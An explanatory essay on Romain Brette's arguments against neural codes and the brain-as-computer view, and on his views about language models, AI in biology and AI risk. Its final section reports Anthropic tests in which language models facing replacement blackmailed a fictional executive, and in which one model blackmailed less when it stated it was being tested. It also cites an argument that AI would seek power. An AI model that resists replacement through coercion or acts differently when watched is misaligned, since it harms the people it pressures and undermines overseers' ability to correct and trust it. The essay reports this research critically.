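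Brette also argues that codes have no structure, and so cannot represent relations. A count of 12 spikes might stand for a position, but nothing about the number 12 represents "to the left of". In reply, Lehky and Sereno also proposed what they call intrinsic coding. One can treat the joint response of a thousand neurons as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions, and the distances between points form a structure. If the responses to a cat and a dog lie close together and the response to a lorry lies far from both, the arrangement mirrors a relation among the things themselves.

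Brette replied that it is the observer who notices these distances, and that the responses stand in the relation but do not represent it. But the distances can matter without an observer. Neurons that have learned to respond to the cat pattern will tend to respond also to the similar dog pattern, so an animal may treat cats and dogs alike. Brette's argument still stands on one point, which is that the distances do not make the patterns about cats and dogs.

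The psychologist C. R. Gallistel defended coding more directly, describing perception as "world-brain communication" and using colour vision as one example. Brette conceded that sensory transduction, the conversion of a physical signal such as light into a biological one such as an ion current, can be treated as communication, so that it makes sense to ask about noise and redundancy, and information theory is the right tool. With reservations, he also conceded this for the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which the retina's output has to pass.

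He would not extend it to perception as a whole. Light reaches the eye whether or not anyone has a concept of it, but the mind may construct the category "tree", in which case the world contains no such message to transmit. Even for colour, the statistics of the environment cannot be the full explanation, since species that share an environment can have different kinds of colour vision.

Gallistel's other example was navigation by the sun. To fly due east, at 90 degrees, when the sun stands at 150 degrees, an animal has to keep the sun 60 degrees to its right. Gallistel concluded that its brain must subtract one angle from the other, and so must encode both. Brette objects that the animal behaves as if it had done the subtraction, which does not establish what its neurons do. He is right that the behaviour does not establish separate neural signals for the two angles. But it does constrain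 the brain, because if the animal holds its course at any time of day and in any direction, something inside it has to depend on both angles.

### Chains and loops

The third argument is that causes in the brain run in loops, whereas a code suggests a one-way sequence from stimulus to message to reader to action. Neurons affect the neurons that excite them, and an animal's movements change what it senses next. Brette compares the brain to a tent, whose poles and canvas hold each other up. He also repeats his earlier point that neurons react to individual spikes, not to spike counts or rates.

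Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, rejected Brette's view that one can ascribe a function to the whole organism but not to its components. They pointed out that biologists ascribe functions to components all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, and both serve the organism's goals. They also defended explaining a mental ability by breaking it into simpler ones, until the parts are so simple that they involve no psychology. Encoding and decoding suit this purpose because one can define them in terms of probabilities alone.

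Brette replied that a component does have a role in the system, but that he opposed studying it in isolation. This position is much weaker than the claim Barack and Jaegle had criticised, and easier to accept. They had conceded that a probabilistic analysis does not determine the content of the messages, which is the gap Brette identified in his argument about readers.

Their other objection was that a system can form a loop even when each pair of its elements stands in a one-way, encoder-to-decoder relation. Engineers routinely approximate continuous, circular systems by computing such steps repeatedly, and deep learning researchers have used this approach to model handwriting, speech and running. Barack and Jaegle accused Brette of a category mistake, arguing that a concept can have a linear structure without the brain having one.

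Brette answered with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three lock. Touching gears must turn in opposite directions, so if the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise. But the third also touches the first, so those two cannot both turn clockwise. Studying the gears two at a time would not reveal this.

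The gear example is a good argument against studying pairs in isolation, but a weaker one against Barack and Jaegle, because the rule for a pair and the arrangement of the gears are enough to predict that the gears will lock. A network simulated in Brian can be predicted in the same way, without stating what its neurons encode. Brette makes a similar point about the stretch reflex, in which a sensory neuron fires when a muscle lengthens and excites a motor neuron that makes the muscle contract. One can explain why the muscle returns to a steady length by showing that the circuit and the muscle together have a stable equilibrium, without looking for a code for length.

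Other commentators, including Roberto Gulli and, separately, Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording, recommended better tests of causation, such as interventions on neurons. Brette replied with a story about an office with ten parking spaces and twelve employees. Those who arrive late find nowhere to park. Anyone who comes earlier finds a space, so an intervention confirms that arrival time is the cause. The boss therefore tells everybody to get up earlier, but two people still have nowhere to park. The intervention correctly showed what happens when one employee arrives earlier and all else stays equal, but it was misleading about the car park as a whole. Jones and Kording would partly agree, since they too called for theories that can handle circular causation.

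Brette calls the picture behind the coding metaphor the "bureaucratic model of the brain". In this model, a clerk looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and leaves it on the next desk. The next clerk can read it at any time, and reading it does not change it. Feedback is an instruction from a superior. The tuning of neurons in the primary visual cortex depends on the task an animal is doing, and this is a problem if their activity is a code with a fixed meaning. Charles Gilbert and Wu Li suggested that higher areas can interpret the activity because they sent the instruction that changed it. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send different instructions, and who instructs those areas.

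This description matches how people often write about the brain, but it is unfair to research on coding as a whole, because many researchers who use the word "coding" look for codes in the precise timing of spikes.

### Too hostile to representation, or too friendly

Several commentators, including Jon Gauthier and colleagues, thought Brette was rejecting representation altogether and had gone too far. Others, such as Fred Keijzer and Stevan Harnad, regretted that he still believed in it. Brette thinks both groups assumed that a representation must be an encoding. On that assumption, his attack on encodings is either an attack on representation or inconsistent.

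Brette thinks that animals do act on things they can no longer sense. A cat can turn its eyes toward the source of a click that lasted only a tenth of a millisecond. It cannot do this by moving until the sounds at its two ears match, because the click has already stopped. Some theorists hope to replace representation entirely with feedback between body and world, but Brette does not think their theories deal with such cases properly.

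Brette prefers to think of representation as a process, and draws on Bickhard's theory that to represent something is to anticipate how one could interact with it. He mentions a children's book in which several animals come across a potty. The frog takes it for a bathtub, the dog for a bowl and the mouse for a slide. Each expects something different from the potty because each could do something different with it. Brette admits that this approach opens more questions than it solves, but considers it better than the coding metaphor, which hides those questions.

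### Separating the senses of "representation"

Some neuroscientists have since tried to say more exactly what their evidence shows. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish four properties that a neural response may have. Barack, one of Brette's critics in 2019, is among the authors. Let $r$ be the response, $s$ the feature it may represent and $n$ some other feature. The first three properties are

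$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r\,|\,s)}{H(r\,|\,s)}$$

$H$ measures how uncertain or variable a quantity is, and $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "once we know". Sensitivity is therefore high if we can infer the feature from the response, and specificity is high if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. Invariance is high if the other feature makes no difference to the response once we know the feature of interest.

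For example, for cone A in the table above, let $s$ be the wavelength and $n$ the intensity, with all four lights equally likely. A current of 0.5 or 2 identifies the wavelength, but a current of 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it, so the sensitivity is 0.5. The specificity is one third. The invariance is zero, because at a given wavelength the current depends entirely on the intensity. If the experimenter fixes the intensity, the sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 1. This increase quantifies Brette's objection to tuning curves. Pohl and colleagues give the same warning themselves, noting that researchers who leave colour out of the analysis can mistake a response to colour for a response to the ripeness of an apple.

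The fourth property is functionality, which means that the brain uses the information in the response. Pohl and colleagues cite Brette, among others, for the point that this is a causal question that correlations cannot settle. The best evidence comes from interventions. When experimenters stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion, the monkey became more likely to report motion in that direction. Pohl and colleagues also distinguish between using a decoder as a statistical tool to measure how much information a response carries, as the ideal observer does, and using it as a model of how the brain reads the response.

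Researchers who keep to these distinctions avoid much of what Brette complained about, because they cannot offer a tuning curve as evidence that the brain uses a signal. The distinctions help less with the problem of the parking spaces, since an intervention on one group of neurons may still reveal little about how the whole system is organised. They do not solve the problem of the reader, because the experimenter still chooses $s$ and measures it independently of the brain. Pohl and colleagues state that they did not design their framework to answer the philosophical question of what a representation is.

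Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a form the system could use, and states that the system does use. They give an example that shows why statistics alone cannot answer the argument against the neural code. Two people look at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image. Their internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are, since the flip loses nothing, yet the person with the glasses reaches left for an object on the right. A representation is supposed to be something that can be wrong, and measuring information does not reveal this error. The person can discover it without an outside observer, when their hand closes on nothing. Bickhard's theory, which emphasizes anticipation, treats this kind of failure as basic.

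## Why Brette says the brain is not a computer, and his views on AI

Coding is one of several engineering ideas that Brette thinks describe the brain badly. In *The Brain, In Theory*, which Princeton University Press published in April 2026, he extends the criticism to computation, information, prediction and optimization. He sums up his thesis as "living organisms are not engineered". Engineers use knowledge to build things for a purpose, whereas Darwin explained how organisms could arise without a plan. Brette prefers to see the brain as "a self-organized, developing community of living entities", in which neurons are cells that keep themselves alive rather than electrical components.

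Àlex Gómez-Marín reviewed the book for *Nature*. In a passage the publisher quotes, he credits it with challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks that limit progress in the field". He was probably sympathetic from the start. He had written one of the commentaries on the 2019 article and appears to have refereed Brette's 2022 paper on brains and computers.

### Who would program a brain?

The argument about computers starts from a definition. Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, reasons roughly as follows:

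1. A computer is something to which a user can give arbitrary instructions in view of a goal.
2. If the brain is a computer, something in it has to play the part of the program. The usual candidate is the synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons.
3. Evolution does not write such a program. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development, but it contains no map of the connections, and natural selection works on random changes without aiming at anything.
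4. Synaptic plasticity, the process by which connections change with experience, does not write one either. It follows particular rules, and a cat cannot use it to program itself to play chess.
5. The brain is therefore not literally a computer.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the brain was literally a computer. Brette points out in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that Penfield could hold this view without contradiction because he believed that a separate mind programmed the brain.

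Many people have drawn the opposite conclusion from a result of 1943. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simple model neurons can carry out any logical function. Each neuron outputs 1 if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \geq \theta$$

and 0 otherwise, where the $x_i$ are its inputs, the $w_i$ their weights and $\theta$ a threshold. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and a threshold of 2, the neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is logical "and". If the threshold is 1, the same neuron computes "or".

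Brette asks who lowers the threshold. In the model, the neurons' activity follows the equations, while the weights and thresholds are parameters set by the modeller. A brain has no modeller to set its parameters. Its synaptic weights change through biological processes, as its activity does, so they are also variables of the system.

He compares the universality of these networks to that of a pile of transistors. The pile "can" compute any computable function if somebody wires it correctly, but nobody would call it a computer. It would become one only with extra machinery that assembled circuits according to a user's instructions. This is a good answer to Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had defined a computer as physical machinery that "can in theory" compute any computable function.

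The argument works less well for people than for brains. In the excerpt, Brette denies that a person can be a computer in any literal sense. Yet in 2022 he had accepted that an educated person doing long multiplication is a computer in a literal, though trivial, sense, and "computer" was originally the name of that job. A clerk with enough paper can follow whatever instructions someone writes down, which looks like being programmable. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) also treats programmability as the criterion for being a computer, and concludes that human brains qualify. Brette could answer that nobody rewrites the clerk's synapses on demand, but this would defend only his claim about brains, not his claim about people.

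### Computing without being programmable

The essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* distinguishes programmable computers from the wider class of machines that run an algorithm, such as a mechanical adder, which can only compute sums. It places the brain in the wider class. Brette largely accepts the distinction. He notes that this is why philosophers usually debate whether the brain computes, rather than whether it is a computer, and that even David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification.

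In the 2022 paper Brette even writes that the brain "certainly computes", since it can work out the position of a source from the sound waves at the two ears. He then asks what the word "computes" adds. If it means only that the animal can tell where the sound came from, "perceives" would do. If it means that the brain produces an inner representation of the position, somebody has to explain what makes it a representation, and Brette's case against neural codes applies. If it means that the brain follows an algorithm, somebody has to find the elementary steps.

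A process can follow laws, and a computer can simulate it, without the process being a computation. The planets obey equations of motion but do not execute a procedure step by step. The same is true of the neurons Brette modeled. The simulator Brian advances the AdEx equations in steps of a fraction of a millisecond, but a real membrane potential does not move in those steps.

In an interview with the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), Brette gives a more definite account of what computing requires than he had before. He starts from what Alan Turing and Alonzo Church were trying to formalize, namely what a person can do with pen and paper by following simple instructions without ingenuity. Brette thinks the paper matters more than the instructions, although most people notice the instructions. To calculate 4 × 3 × 2, a person writes down 12 and comes back to it for the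 next step. If the 12 changed to 11 in the meantime, the answer would be 22 instead of 24.

Electrical circuits fluctuate, so to store a binary digit as steadily as ink does, engineers had to build the flip-flop, a circuit that settles into one of two stable states. A clock ensures that the circuits affect each other only after they have settled. Neurons, by contrast, affect each other all the time, and their spikes are events that can't be reread later.

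Gallistel, who had defended neural codes against Brette, agrees that computation needs stable symbols. Since he also thinks animals compute, for instance when they track their position while moving, he looks for the symbols in stable molecules inside neurons. Brette replies that stability can come from the organization of a living system. Half the proteins in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, are replaced in about a week, yet the neurons keep their shape. He also accepts that networks of neurons can settle into stable states, and that an animal with no symbols in its head could still compute with pen and paper.

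Analogue computers are a difficulty for this account. In an electronic one, changing voltages represent quantities such as the speed of a falling body, and the machine solves an equation as they change. It has no stable symbols to reread during the calculation, but Brette's 2022 paper counts analogue machines as computers. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) uses real machines, including analogue ones, to look for empirical criteria that would settle whether a brain computes. If the brain resembles an analogue computer, its fluctuations are no objection to the claim that it computes. The question would then be whether its variables represent anything, as the voltages do, which is also the question in the dispute over neural codes. The programmability argument therefore does not challenge most computational neuroscience, because most people in the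 field claim only that the brain computes.

Brette also distinguishes brains from machines by where their goals come from. A computation has a goal, since its result can be right or wrong, but in a machine the goal comes from whoever built or programmed it. A living thing has to keep drawing energy from its surroundings or it falls apart, and Brette traces much goal-directed behaviour to this need. Even *Paramecium*, which has no nervous system, has this need. He told Brain Inspired that nothing in current AI looks "even remotely" like an autonomous agent in this sense. He was sceptical that anyone could ever build one, but said he had no very good argument for this view.

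### Are language models conscious?

In June 2023, well before the book, Brette discussed large language models in a blog post, *Notes on consciousness. (XI) Why large language models are not conscious*. These programs, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word of a text. Brette thinks their fluency has little bearing on whether they are conscious. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a program that converses perfectly in Chinese, and argued that a person could carry out its rules by hand without understanding Chinese. Philosophers debated this case for decades before such programs existed.

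One of Brette's arguments is that the numbers a language model uses for words are arbitrary. Suppose a model's designers use 812 for "banana" and 97 for "yellow". If they had swapped the two numbers in the training text and in the table that turns outputs back into words, users would notice no difference. In a standard network, one can even make the swap after training, because exchanging the corresponding entries in the input and output tables leaves all the calculations in between unchanged. So nothing about 812 ties it to the fruit. Brette concludes that if the program had an experience, it would be about nothing in particular, and that an experience about nothing is not an experience. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to mean something to that system and not only to its users.

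The swap shows that the labels are arbitrary. But the neurons that fire when a person thinks of a banana are presumably just as arbitrary, so the meaning must come from something other than the labels. For animals, Brette says it comes from acting on the world and sensing what happens. Developers now also train models on images, and some models control robots or operate software and receive the results. A banana in front of a camera causes the numbers the camera produces, so those numbers do not depend on a convention about words. Brette could object that the model still has only numbers. But a brain has only spikes, and he does not think this prevents an animal from knowing about the world. His remark that a language model "has never seen a banana" is therefore a weaker objection to these systems than to one that learned from text alone. It does not follow that these systems are conscious,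 since Brette treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

His other main argument is that an experience is something one does, not a state one is in. In the television series *Bewitched*, a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, then carries on without noticing a gap. If seeing a face were just having one's neurons in a certain state, people frozen while looking at a face would go on seeing it the whole time, which seems wrong to Brette. He argues that a list of the activation values in a neural network therefore cannot be an experience.

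Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, can agree with Brette about the frozen people. They can say that an experience is a process in which each state causes the next, and that freezing would stop the process. But a language model producing an answer is also a process, in which each word depends on the words before it. So the thought experiment rules out experience in a frozen network but doesn't settle whether a running one could have it.

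Brette admits that he does not know what consciousness requires, or whether anyone could build a conscious machine. He says one can still rule out some candidates, such as an object made of a piece of his finger and two coins in a fountain in Rome. Its parts do not interact, so it has no properties beyond theirs. But the parts of a language model do interact, so his confidence that it is not conscious has to rest mainly on the grounding argument.

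### Does a contradictory corpus make a contradictory model?

In a later post, *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Brette argues that language models "will always bullshit", and that making them larger cannot fix this. A large collection of text contains both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat". A model that predicts text well will continue either line of thought, depending on the prompt, and sound confident both times. Removing the bad sources would not help much, because science itself is a debate between theories that contradict each other.

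This is a fair description of a model trained only to predict. But developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common formulation, the ideal outcome of this training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

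where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model has to stay to its old behaviour. Suppose that the text leads the model to the right answer 30 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the right answer's weight becomes 0.3 × $e^4$, or about 16.4, against 0.7 for the wrong ones, so the model now gives it 96 per cent of the time. The text is as contradictory as before.

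Brette's narrower claim, that scale alone does not resolve contradictions, still holds, because checking answers is a different remedy from adding scale. His worry also applies where no program can check the answer, as with rival interpretations of an experiment. In another post, *No, chatbots are not scientists*, he argues that science is an ethical commitment to backing up one's claims, and that only persons can make this commitment. He accepts chatbots for finding papers, or for writing code that the user can easily check. But he rarely checks the code behind a paper he is reviewing, so he has to trust its authors. Computer-checked proofs require much less of this trust, but most of biology still depends on it.

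### Mathematics, proteins and organisms

In *Will AI solve biology?*, Brette replies to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous progress in biology and medicine. Brette answers that AI's breakthroughs have come in games, coding and mathematics, which are defined entirely by rules. The laws of biology, he argues, are rough models of something people only partly understand, so learning something new about life requires studying life. He cites the Human Brain Project, which received about a billion euros on the promise of simulating the brain and testing drugs on the simulation. In his view, none of its models helped anyone understand cognition or neurological disease.

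He also doubts that AI can spot neglected discoveries early. In hindsight, one can always find hints of a breakthrough in the old literature, but at the time nobody can tell them from the hints that lead nowhere. His example is neural networks, which most researchers gave up on in the 1990s because they reasonably expected training to get stuck in poor solutions. It came as a surprise when very large networks mostly avoided this.

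AI's success in mathematics fits Brette's contrast, since mathematics is on the formal side. It also suggests how AI can get around the problem of choosing promising directions. A model can try many approaches to a problem quickly, and if a program can check each proof, nobody has to know in advance which approach will work. In biology, a single attempt often means months of experiments, so the same strategy takes far longer.

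Protein design is a harder case for Brette, because the designs are tested in a laboratory. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, used an AI model to design new proteins, made them, and found that some of them bound their intended targets. AI can evidently do useful work outside formal domains when its output can be tested by experiment.

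Brette had allowed for something like this. He calls the prediction of how molecules interact with proteins a promising use of AI, but adds that binding does not reveal whether a drug cures anything or what else it does to the body, which still has to be learned from organisms. Transformer, in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, notes that more than $70 billion went into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, and that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. Since trials take years, the lack of a marketed drug is better evidence of how long development takes than of whether it will succeed.

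### Corporations as misaligned machines

In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2023, Brette considers the fear that AI might escape human control. He concedes that an algorithm designed to optimize some criterion might harm people without having a mind or any ill will, if it were given powerful means of acting in the world. He also accepts that it is hard to make sure the criterion matches human values, which is known as the alignment problem. "We are clearly not there", he writes, but he accepts that such harm is possible in the future.

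Brette argues that such entities already exist. They are large corporations, which he calls "profit robots" because they maximize profit by any available means. Other institutions own most of their shares, they operate across borders, which limits any one state's power over them, and they spend heavily to influence customers and lawmakers. A company cannot go to prison, so it treats the law as one more cost. Brette's main example is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to hide their emissions during official tests. He says "evil AI fantasies" distract from these organizations, which AI will make even more powerful.

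The comparison can equally support concern about AI. If societies struggle to control organizations of people who act at human speed, they may find it harder to control software that acts faster and has no employees who might refuse an order or talk to the press. A company cannot go to prison, but American courts jailed two Volkswagen employees. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans, because power is useful for almost any objective. Brette says much the same about corporations and lobbying. One can worry about both corporations and AI, especially since corporations are building the AI.

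The claim that "we are clearly not there" has also become dated. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which language models had access to a fictional company's email. When the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace them, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail without being asked to. The people were invented and the scenario left the models few other options, so this is far from AI taking control of anything. It is also hard to infer from such tests how a model would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real.
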